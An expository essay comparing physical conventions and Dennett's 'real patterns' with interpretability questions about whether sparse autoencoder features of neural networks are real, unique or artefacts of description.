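Suppose a researcher posits a feature to explain behaviour that a model's known features leave unexplained. If the feature fits that behaviour, its status is like Neptune's before Galle observed the planet. The researcher still needs evidence that wasn't used to posit the feature, such as the effect of an intervention on a new class of inputs. There may instead be no missing feature, and the general picture of how features combine may be slightly wrong.

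### Potential energy

A ball of mass m at height h has gravitational potential energy m·g·h, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The height has to be measured from somewhere. Take a 2 kg ball held 3 metres above a floor, with a basement another 3 metres down:

| | Heights measured from the floor | Heights measured from the basement |
|---|---|---|
| Energy before the drop | 58.8 J | 117.6 J |
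| Energy on reaching the floor | 0 J | 58.8 J |
| Energy lost | 58.8 J | 58.8 J |
| Speed on reaching the floor | 7.7 m/s | 7.7 m/s |

Setting the potential energy lost equal to ½·m·v² gives a landing speed of v = √58.8, or about 7.7 metres per second, if one ignores air resistance. The zero of potential energy is a convention, so whether the ball "really" had 58.8 or 117.6 joules has no answer, but the ball lands equally hard whichever zero is chosen.

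Even differences in potential energy depend on a choice. Dewar and Weatherall (2017), in *On Gravitational Energy in Newtonian Theories*, explain that one can add to the potential any function with the same slope everywhere in space, provided that one also changes the standard of unaccelerated motion to match. For the ball, this means one can treat free fall as the unaccelerated state. The potential is then the same at 3 metres as at the floor, so the difference of 58.8 joules disappears. The ball loses no energy and stays where it is, while the floor accelerates upwards for 0.78 seconds and hits it at 7.7 metres per second, just as hard as before.

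Dewar and Weatherall show that the energy density of a gravitational field has the same defect, and describe such quantities as "more like bookkeeping devices than anything more physical". They acknowledge that this is controversial. Someone could insist that only one of the descriptions is right about which bodies are accelerating, but would then have to believe in a fact that no observation of moving bodies could reveal.

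They add that if all the matter in the universe lies within a bounded region, it is natural to require the potential to approach zero far away. That generally leaves just one potential, for which the universe's centre of mass does not accelerate. So a quantity that is conventional in general can still have a natural value in special circumstances.

### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

Physicists can also be wrong about which quantities are only bookkeeping. In electromagnetism, they calculate the magnetic field B from a vector potential A. Many choices of A give the same B, because adding the gradient of any function to A leaves B unchanged. In classical physics, charges respond only to the fields. Weatherall notes that the standard interpretation therefore treats potentials that differ only by such a gradient as descriptions of the same physical situation, but that the status of the vector potential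 arguably changes in quantum mechanics.

The main reason is an effect that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted in 1959. Split a beam of electrons so that half goes to the left of a long coil and half to the right, then bring the halves together so that they interfere. The coil keeps its magnetic field inside, so the electrons travel only where B is zero. Yet turning up the current in the coil shifts the interference pattern, by a phase of

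e·Φ / ħ

where e is the electron's charge, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and Φ is the magnetic flux inside the coil. Φ is also what one gets by adding up A along the closed loop that the two paths form. Experiments confirmed the effect, most convincingly in 1986, when Akira Tonomura and colleagues used a ring-shaped magnet wrapped in a superconductor to stop the field leaking out.

The value of the potential A at any single point is still a convention. Adding a gradient to A changes its value at most points but not its total around a closed loop. That total has observable effects on electrons even when they never pass through the magnetic field. Some physicists conclude that the potential is real. Others think that the field acts where it is absent, or that the totals around loops are the basic physical quantities. Earlier physicists had judged which quantities had no physical effect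 by considering only classical forces, the effects they knew about.

A comparison with the axes of the residual stream illustrates that whether something is a convention depends on which effects one considers. If rotating the axes leaves every output unchanged, the choice of axes makes no difference to the finished network's behaviour. But training is sensitive to that choice. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser caused the unusually large values along some axes. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the large values in a model with only 12 million parameters and attributed them to Adam. So two networks that differ only by a rotation, and now give identical outputs, would generally start to give different ones if a developer went on training them with Adam.

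### Temperature and atoms

No single molecule has a temperature. In a gas such as helium, the average kinetic energy of an atom is (3/2)·k·T, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. An enormous number of different arrangements of the atoms have the same T, so the temperature doesn't determine the position or velocity of any particular atom.

Temperature nevertheless appears in exact laws. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_h and releases it at T_c can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work. Between 500 and 300 kelvin the limit is 40%, whether the engine runs on steam, helium or anything else. The temperature scale is partly conventional. The Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, and only the size of its unit is arbitrary. Changing the unit doesn't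 change the ratio T_c/T_h, so the engine's limit stays the same.

*Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) uses temperature and pressure as familiar examples of higher-level variables and proposes a test for new ones, including those that machines learn from physical data. The relationship in which the variable appears must hold under every change that the relevant theory treats as irrelevant, just as the limit on a heat engine's efficiency stays the same when the working fluid changes. The theory must settle which changes are irrelevant independently of the results, because otherwise researchers could excuse any failure by deciding afterwards that the change was relevant.

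*Interpretability through two lenses* makes the comparison with temperature directly. It expresses hope for a thermodynamics of language models, with a few collective variables and general principles, and contrasts this with the study of features and circuits, which it likens to biologists cataloguing insect species and genetic pathways. A reader objected in the comments that a one-sentence rhyme can jailbreak a leading model, and that a single variable averaged over millions of parameters would miss it. So features would have to be much finer-grained than temperature to be useful for safety. But temperature is a counterexample to one argument against features, that nothing can be real if it is missing from the complete list of microscopic parts.

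The case for atoms was different, because they were supposed to be the microscopic parts. Around 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach still thought them at best a convenient fiction. Jean Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number N, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance called a mole. In one method he watched tiny grains of resin jiggle about in water. Einstein had worked out in 1905 that if molecules were striking the grains, the average squared distance a grain moves along one axis in time t should be

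⟨x²⟩ = R·T·t / (3π·η·a·N)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the water and a the radius of the grain. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he could solve for N. He also obtained it from the way the grains thin out with height, and collected values from the blueness of the sky, radioactivity, heat radiation and the electric charge on droplets. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, more than a dozen values fell between roughly 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

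The argument runs:

1. The methods rely on different areas of physics, so an error in one would not be expected to produce the same error in the others.
2. They all give nearly the same number.
3. If there were no molecules to count, this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.
4. So there are molecules, and this is roughly how many a mole contains.

Ostwald had accepted atoms by 1909. But van Fraassen, a constructive empiricist, argues that Perrin connected a theoretical quantity to measurement in many ways, which any good theory needs, and that one can admire this without believing in atoms. Still, the agreement among the measurements seems to call for an explanation, and realists have a simple one, that atoms exist.

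One could make a similar argument for a feature if an SAE, a probe and an intervention all picked out the same direction for "French". The strength of that argument depends on how independent the methods are. All three typically rely on the assumption that the concept corresponds to a direction, and a researcher may well have run them on the same activations, so a single mistake could distort all three results. Perrin's measurements of grains in water and of the colour of the sky had much less in common.

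### What is convention inside a network

Several recent papers apply the physicists' test to neural networks by changing the description of a network without changing its outputs, then checking which of its supposed properties change too. Physicists call the freedom to change a description in this way gauge freedom, and the physicist Cain (2026) borrows the term in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a related principle from Barbiero and colleagues. If two equivalent internal descriptions lead to different explanations, the difference comes from the interpreter's choice of description, not from the model. The paper cautions that nobody has yet spelled out how violating this principle makes particular methods fail.

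The simplest case is rescaling. One can double a feature's strength and halve its direction without any effect on the activation:

1·(0.6, 0.8) = 2·(0.3, 0.4)

Saying that the food feature has a strength of 2 is therefore like saying that the ball has 117.6 joules of potential energy. The strength means little until someone has fixed the length of the feature's direction. Ratios don't depend on that length, so when Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge coefficient to ten times its usual maximum, the intervention would have been the same on any scale.

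The standard SAE penalty adds up the coefficients, so it depends on their scale. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction the same. To prevent training from lowering the penalty this way, researchers typically fix the length of each direction at 1, which is a sensible convention rather than a discovery about the network.

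Rotation is more complicated, because it leaves the network's function unchanged only under certain conditions:

- Every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it must change to match. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output step must share one rotation.
- The normalisation step, which keeps the size of activations under control, must not depend on the axes. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its overall size. Rotation does not affect that, but RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that with the gains in place (and no two coordinates sharing the same gains throughout the model), the only rotations and reflections allowed are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Full rotation becomes possible if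 one first merges the gains into the neighbouring weights.
- An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. In its usual form it allows only reordering, plus one sign flip applied to every coordinate at once.

Sweeney tested the permitted changes on seven models, and no output score changed by more than about 0.0001. By contrast, flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, shifted the outputs by 105.8. Under the permitted changes, coordinate 17 in one copy of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy that behaves identically. Sweeney calls the question "which neuron is this?" ill-posed until someone has specified the coordinates.

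Stretching the space, unlike rotating it, changes the vector lengths that normalisation depends on. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that one can multiply the residual stream by a different number at each layer and still compute the same function, but only by adding a multiplier that a standard transformer does not have, so the result is a different architecture.

There is more freedom inside an attention head. The head computes how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. If all the queries are multiplied by an invertible matrix, and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse, every dot product stays the same, but the angles between keys can change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the angle between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes.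 The paper applies this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to how similar their keys are. KeyDiff could discard different tokens on two versions of a model with identical outputs.

Neurons behind an elementwise nonlinearity allow far fewer such changes. For example, ReLU turns the pair of values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), a layer with the common nonlinearity GELU permits only reordering of its neurons, while ReLU permits somewhat more, such as doubling a neuron's value and halving the weights applied to it.

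There is therefore much better reason to regard the neuron axes as part of the network than there is for the axes of the residual stream. Passing the invariance test shows that an axis is not an arbitrary choice, but the axis can still stand for more than one thing. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by how much change of description they survive. Some of their results, in plain terms:

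| Change to the activation space | Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Lengths, distances, angles, an SAE's reconstruction error | Individual coordinates |
| Rotation plus uniform enlargement | Angles, cosine similarity, nearest neighbours | Lengths, the size of a steering vector |
| Any invertible stretching | The number of independent dimensions, which subspaces contain which | Angles, nearest neighbours |

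The last row matters because interpretability researchers routinely use cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors). Cain trained a small network on handwritten digits, stretched the activations entering its final layer and adjusted that layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about two of each image's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) found something similar in five larger models. Its test used a statistic with a fixed threshold to separate inputs that contained the relevant evidence from inputs that didn't. Changes of description that left the models' functions intact altered a median of 26% of these classifications, while rerunning the test with a new random seed altered none of 1,200.

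Stretching an axis also changes the measured similarity between a probe and a steering vector. Suppose both are (1, 1), and someone doubles every value on the first axis. The steering vector is a displacement, so it becomes (2, 1). The probe has to give the same readings as before, so its first weight must halve, giving (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8. Yao and colleagues conclude that one can compare the two only after choosing a geometry for the space. Anyone hoping to copy Perrin by showing that a probe and a steering vector agree would have to justify that choice first.

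Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact even if other weights would have computed the same function. But it is a fact about those weights and the training run that produced them, so researchers should check that it holds across other runs before they claim anything more general.

None of this settles the dispute over the activation (2.6, 0.8), where one dictionary has directions for "French" and "food" and the other has the two axes. Rotating the space rotates both dictionaries, and they remain different. Yao and colleagues describe another freedom that does relate them, which is to mix the directions together and unmix the coefficients to match. This leaves the reconstruction exactly the same but generally changes the sparsity penalty, which rules out all mixtures except reorderings and sign flips. The penalty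 plays a similar role to the requirement that the gravitational potential fade to zero far away, which is natural only if matter occupies a bounded region. Likewise, a preference for few coefficients is natural only if the network really builds its activations from a few directions at a time.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

Physical quantities appear in general laws. The formula for potential energy applies to any ball near the Earth's surface, and N is the same for every gas, but a feature may exist in only one trained model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms particular networks have learned, and done less to explain how and why they form. This lack of generality makes features less like gravity but not less real, since Neptune is real and no law of physics mentions it.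 The bigger problem is that nobody has a general law for working out which features a network must contain, whereas Le Verrier could calculate Neptune's position from a well-tested one.

Perrin's argument for hidden parts is a poor match too, since a network's weights and activations are not hidden. Temperature is a closer match, since someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a room would still find it useful. But physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules, which explains why they can use temperature and safely ignore the other details of the molecules' motion. Researchers have no general derivation of this kind for features, even though they can look up every number it would start from.

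Finally, feature descriptions leave errors, which a choice of convention does not. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions usually makes the model's predictions worse, whereas measuring heights from the basement instead of the floor never makes a prediction worse. The features can also be wrong even when the error is small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Similarly, Newton's law and the known planets accounted for more than 90% of the drift in Mercury's orbit, but the planet Le Verrier proposed to explain the rest did not exist.

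## Patterns that are real because they compress and predict

SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, so anyone who thinks their features are real needs a sense of "real" that allows for some error. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) developed one for beliefs and desires. People predict each other's behaviour very successfully by attributing beliefs to one another, although nobody can point to a belief in a brain. Dennett proposed that beliefs are patterns, and that we can test objectively whether a pattern exists.

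### Shorter than the bit map

Dennett's first example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one at a time takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this list the bit map. The picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. The description may include exceptions. One of Dennett's pictures shows five black bars with a few stray dots, and "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…" is still much shorter than the bit map.

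To see how errors affect a pattern's value, take a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats ten 1s and ten 0s, and flip some of the bits at random. An exact description has to give the rule and then identify the flipped bits. If a fraction p of the bits are wrong, the most compact way to identify them takes about

10,000 · [−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Bits that break the rule | Cost of identifying them | Saving, before paying for the rule |
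|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810 bits | 9,190 bits |
| 25% | 8,110 bits | 1,890 bits |
| 49% | 9,997 bits | 3 bits |
| 50% | 10,000 bits | None |

When 25% of the bits are errors, the pattern is still there and still predicts the next bit correctly three times out of four, but it compresses the data much less. At 49% errors, using the rule saves fewer bits than it takes to state the rule. This answers the worry that any data fit any pattern if we allow enough noise.

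The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made a similar comparison with noisy checkerboard images, which Geometry Matters reproduces. Each image was 65 KB uncompressed. As the noise increased, the compressed size rose from 1 KB to 65 KB, at which point compression saved nothing.

### Gliders and beliefs

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off, and one rule updates every cell at each tick. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. As with a neural network, anyone can inspect the whole system and calculate its next state exactly.

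Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a shape of five cells that reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal, although no cell itself moves. After 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal, provided nothing gets in its way. One can work that out in one's head, whereas calculating it cell by cell means applying the rule 4,000 times. Dennett also describes larger objects, such as "eaters" that destroy gliders, and explains that one could build a whole computer out of these parts, on a display about three kilometres across. If the computer were playing chess, the best way to predict the cells would be to think about good chess moves.

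Gliders pass the bit-map test, but so does the starting grid plus the rule, which reproduces every later state exactly. So gliders mostly save calculation, and Dennett's argument relies on this as well as on the length of the description. He makes the same point about people. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles.

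### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett places his view of beliefs among four others. In the blog post *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke finds a counterpart for each in the debate over concepts in AI models.

| | Beliefs | Concepts in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought" | Each concept has its own representation in the weights |
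| Donald Davidson and Dennett | Beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and real because they predict it so well | Concepts lack a one-to-one representation but are real enough, because they help people predict and control models |
| Richard Rorty | The pattern is only in the eye of the beholder | Whether concepts are real is the wrong question, and only their usefulness matters |
| Paul Churchland | There are no beliefs, and neuroscience will supply better terms | Concepts are not real, and future research will reveal how models actually work |

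Dennett uses a second set of pictures to answer Fodor, who thought that a neat pattern in behaviour must come from a neat pattern inside the head, with noise added on the way out. Dennett started with dots that clustered loosely around five centres, then repeatedly moved a small window to random places and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although the procedure didn't specify where a bar should begin or end. Likewise, a model could behave as though it had a sharply defined concept of "French" even if its internal states shade into one another.

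Dennett answers Rorty by pointing to the track record. Astrology, he says, also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". He replies to Churchland that a lower-level theory would predict more but might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use. Goedecke is less sure that this holds for AI, because interpretability is so young that its main theory could change within a year or two.

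### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data. Suppose a sequence of 10,000 dots repeats eight black dots, two random dots, eight white dots and two random dots. Jones describes it as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, grouping each random pair with the stretch after it. Brown also describes runs of ten black and ten white, but groups each random pair with the stretch before it. They disagree about all 2,000 random dots, and each is wrong about roughly half of them.

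If Brown and Jones each treat the mistakes as noise that could fall anywhere, correcting a 10% error rate takes about 4,690 bits. Both descriptions are then less than half as long as the bit map, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. Jones counts some of the dots that fit Brown's pattern as noise, and vice versa, but nothing in the data makes one of them right about where the bars begin.

Dennett thinks beliefs can be like this. Two people might predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella equally well from different accounts of what she believes and wants, yet disagree even about whether she will take her own life. Whoever turns out to be wrong can attribute the failure to noise, as the other has done on other occasions. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. Here he disagrees with Davidson, who compared rival accounts to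 the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Those scales express the same temperatures in different numbers, so switching between them never changes a prediction.

However, the ragged bars have a third description, which specifies which dots are random. It needs only 2,000 bits plus a slightly longer rule, so it is shorter than both of the others. According to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, there is a general technique for building the smallest model of a random process that predicts as well as the signal allows. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield later proved that this model is essentially unique for a wide class of processes. Rival descriptions like Jones's and Brown's may then be two simplifications of one best model. But the best model of a complicated system could be far too large for anyone to use, and there need not be a single best way to simplify it.

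### Decoders that can find anything

Goedecke raises a problem for any view of this kind. A long row of zeros "encodes" the prime numbers if the decoder picks out the zeros in positions 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Goedecke cannot recognise German verbs, but a mind-reader who knew German could combine his brain's reactions to particular sequences of letters into a pattern that occurs whenever he sees a German verb. In both cases the knowledge is in the decoder. A powerful enough probe could find a concept in a language model in the same way, which is why researchers limit how powerful their probes are.

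The obvious reply is to count the decoder as part of the description, as Dennett does in a footnote. Sending the single letter F seems to transmit a picture in very few bits, but the receiver has to know which picture F stands for, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names up to 900 bits long. Millhouse (2021) makes counting the decoder the central requirement. He holds that a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute the interpretation, and he argues that this gives a stronger realism than Dennett's.

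Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, set out the mathematics that one needs to make this precise. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S, and K(S|T) is the length of the shortest one that does so when it has T as an input. The information that T carries about S is

I(S:T) = K(S) − K(S|T).

If S is a list of primes and T is a row of zeros, a program given T still has to compute the primes. The zeros carry no information about the list except its length, so the reply works.

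This criterion needs an addition to handle the German verbs. Goedecke's brain registers the letters he sees, and the letters largely determine which words are verbs, so his brain activity carries information about verbs, as does the printed page. Suppose a program needs a million bits to find the verbs in printed German. A program that reads Goedecke's brain would need the same knowledge of German, so it would be about as long. One that reads a German speaker's brain might need only 10,000 bits, because the speaker's brain has already largely worked out which words are verbs. Before crediting a brain or a network with a concept, one should therefore check that the decoder is much shorter than the one needed for the raw input.

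One has to limit a decoder's running time as well as its length, because a short decoder can be very slow. A short program could find the best move in any chess position by searching every possible continuation, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe. Judged only by length, the best move would count as easy to decode from a photograph of the board.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding German verbs, the million-bit program shrinks to a single word. Suñé and Martínez mention the worry that a suitably odd language could make any data look patterned, and the standard answer, which is to use a language whose basic machinery is very small. If translating programs from one language to another adds at most 5,000 bits, changing the language could cancel the 1,890 bits saved on the sequence with 25% errors,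 but not a saving of 990,000 bits. So the standard answer is convincing for large savings on large amounts of data, but weak for small ones.

Decoding an SAE's descriptions of activations requires its dictionary, so the dictionary's size counts when checking whether the SAE compresses them. Suppose an activation has 4,000 entries of 8 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. An SAE with 16 million directions describes it using 100 of them, with 24 bits to name each direction and 8 bits for its strength, or 3,200 bits in total. The dictionary itself takes up 512 billion bits, so the SAE saves nothing until it has described about 18 million activations. A language model produces that many at one layer while processing fewer than 200 novels, so the dictionary's size is not a serious objection. Reconstruction errors may be a serious one, because this calculation ignores them and recording them exactly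 could use up much of the saving.

### Patterns one could do without

Dennett's test counts many patterns as real. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in 2007, under which a pattern is real only if leaving it out would make our description of the world incomplete. Someone who already has the third description of the ragged bars saves nothing more by learning where Jones or Brown thinks the bars begin, so neither of their patterns counts as real under this test. Suñé and Martínez show that Ladyman and Ross's formal definition fails to exclude redundant patterns, and they offer a replacement based on K(S|T).

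This requirement may exclude too much in a neural network. Features add no information for someone who already has the full trace of a computation, just as gliders add none for someone who has the rule and the starting grid. Anyone who wants to count gliders and features as real has to either compare them only with other descriptions at the same level of detail or give them credit for the calculation they save. Either choice brings back some of the dependence on human purposes that the stricter test was supposed to remove.

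### The charge of instrumentalism

Critics can argue that Dennett's position is instrumentalism under another name:

1. Instrumentalists say that talk of beliefs is a good tool for prediction, and ask for nothing more.
2. Dennett calls beliefs real because talk of them is an efficient way to predict behaviour.
3. So he agrees with the instrumentalists about everything except the word "real".

Dennett declined to choose between the labels, writing that "the view itself is clearer than either." Ladyman and Ross are more open about their position, and Suñé and Martínez quote them as endorsing "a version of instrumentalism" about individual objects, including chairs and electrons, alongside realism about what science describes.

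The second premise leaves out part of Dennett's view. Whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the data, regardless of whether anyone has looked for one. If someone rewrites the picture of the bars as a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anybody will notice a pattern. The short description still exists, although it isn't useful to anyone until someone thinks of it. Dennett is therefore a realist about whether there is a pattern. The charge is more accurate for his view of rival patterns, because he says the choice between them is up to the observer and depends on practical considerations.

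Goedecke's post contains both readings. In the main text, he says that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is a useful tool for predicting. In a footnote, he offers realists a different version, in which usefulness is what entitles us to be confident that the pattern tracks something real. An untested direction does not yet exist as a feature on the first reading, while on the second it may well exist but nobody is entitled to say so.

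### Grammar in language models

Linguists have recently argued about whether grammar is a real pattern, and where the pattern is. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) starts from the fact that language models learn to write grammatically without built-in grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". Models do this well enough to look as if they follow a rule, but their internal processes are probably messy and may correspond only loosely to a category like "grammatical subject".

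Futrell and Mahowald argue that the category is real anyway. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict people's movements from atomic physics but had no idea that anyone wanted coffee. A theory of verb agreement that mentioned only neurons would likewise be accurate but far too cumbersome. Futrell and Mahowald sum up their view as "Compressibility is structure", but add that linguists should not stop at calling a regularity a real pattern.

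The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2026 with 25 commentaries. In one of them, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the sentences that people and models produce or in whatever goes on inside them. They also object that the Game of Life suggests the opposite picture, since its simple rules are at the bottom and its complicated behaviour is on top. If language is like that, formal grammar could be the basic rules rather than a convenient summary of something messier.

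Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. A pattern can be real without matching any single mechanism. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, but they have never thought about it and probably have nothing in their heads that corresponds to that particular belief.

This answers the objection about Life, but the location of the pattern still matters for interpretability. A rule of grammar can compress a model's sentences without compressing its activations. Someone who shows that a model's answers fit the concept "deception" has found a pattern in the answers, and needs separate evidence for one inside the model. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) make a similar distinction in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, arguing that language models can capture the modal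 structure of language (roughly, what is possible in it and what is not) even if they do not reveal all its mechanisms.

In another commentary, Raphaël Millière objects that "real pattern" is too loose a term for what interpretability researchers can discover, since many statistical regularities would qualify. He wants to know which algorithm a model uses, meaning the steps that lead from input to output. Patterns in outputs are not always enough to determine which one it uses, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, a program can calculate the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8…) by adding up from the start or by repeatedly breaking each number down into the two before it.

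Millière proposes using patching. Suppose a researcher thinks certain directions in a model's activations store whether the subject is singular or plural. They copy the values along those directions from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the hypothesis is right, the predicted verb should change from "are" to "is", and the same swap should work on many other sentences. Millière accepts that with a complicated enough mapping, one could say any network runs any algorithm, which is the decoder problem again. He would therefore allow only fairly simple mappings and require the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions on unfamiliar inputs.

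Futrell and Mahowald share Millière's enthusiasm for these experiments but expect less tidy answers, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that is not there. They also point out that many of the brain's computations are only approximate, so a network should not need an exact, clearly separated circuit to be credited with grammar. Millière's tests can allow for approximation, since a swap that changes the verb in 90% of sentences is still good evidence. But researchers would then have to say how often the swap can fail before they give up the claim that the model uses that algorithm.

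## Features: whether a network has one correct set of them

Dennett accepted that the same dots could contain two different patterns. But many interpretability researchers have hoped that a neural network has a single list of features of its own, comparable to the periodic table in chemistry, and that any good method would find it given enough computing power.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, named and criticised a version of this hope in a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a large enough catalogue of interpretable features, each with its own direction, would describe a network's entire computation. The hypothesis combines assumptions about linearity and monosemanticity, and people who talk about *the* features of a network usually add uniqueness:

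- **Linearity:** all the features a network uses, or the vast majority, have their own directions.
- **Monosemanticity:** each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without studying the rest of the network.
- **Uniqueness:** only one catalogue does the job.

Any of these, such as monosemanticity, could be false while the others are true. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network could represent its counter with a separate direction. But nothing in the input or output corresponds to being on the seventh repetition, so a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate this direction would probably see no pattern in them.

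Smith argues against linearity using the chess program AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of how a long search came out, the reason may not be stored anywhere inside it. Smith calls such knowledge tacit, a term borrowed from Dennett. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, but the example still shows that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly.

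Combinations of features threaten uniqueness because an SAE can learn them in place of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes, all of length 1 and at right angles. It represents a red circle as red + circle, with two coefficients that add up to 2. A large enough SAE could instead learn a "red circle" direction, also of length 1, and describe the same activation with one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations than for the six directions the network really has. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, it would be lower for 400 directions than for 40.

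This matters for safety because some researchers, including Elhage and colleagues, have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. A longer list is not necessarily closer to complete. Smith later thought the essay should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong.

### How the list depends on the researcher

Written as a formula, a standard SAE minimises the average over many activations h of

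‖h − (z_1·D_1 + … + z_m·D_m)‖² + λ·(z_1 + … + z_m)

where ‖ ‖² is squared length, the D_i are directions of length 1, and the coefficients z_i are never negative. A popular newer version, TopK, drops the second term and simply keeps the k largest coefficients. Either way, the researcher chooses the dictionary size m, the sparsity (through λ or k), the texts and the random seed that sets the starting weights. If there is one correct list, the choice of seed should hardly matter, and larger dictionaries should get closer and closer to the list. Experiments between 2023 and 2025 suggested otherwise.

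Anthropic researchers described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained dictionaries of many sizes on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. A dictionary with 512 directions had one feature for base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 directions had three: one mostly for the letters in such strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode readable text.

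In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues reported a more awkward version, called feature absorption. They looked for features that track a word's first letter, because the correct answer is always known. One SAE had a feature for words starting with S that was active on nearly all of them but not on "short". The SAE also had a direction for the word "short", which had absorbed the S direction. If the activation for "short" is S + T, where T is specific to that word, an SAE needs two coefficients to represent it with separate S and T directions, but only one if it learns S + T as a single direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

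In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same data, differing only in random seed, shared only about 30% of their features. Each SAE had 131,072 directions. SAEs with the λ penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

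In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues then argued that larger dictionaries do not approach a list of basic units. Working mainly on GPT-2, they added directions from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something, while others only duplicated what its existing directions already captured. They also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of another SAE's dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation. The second SAE had about 2,300 directions, used around four to reconstruct each original direction, and explained a little over half of the variance in the originals. It broke a direction for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

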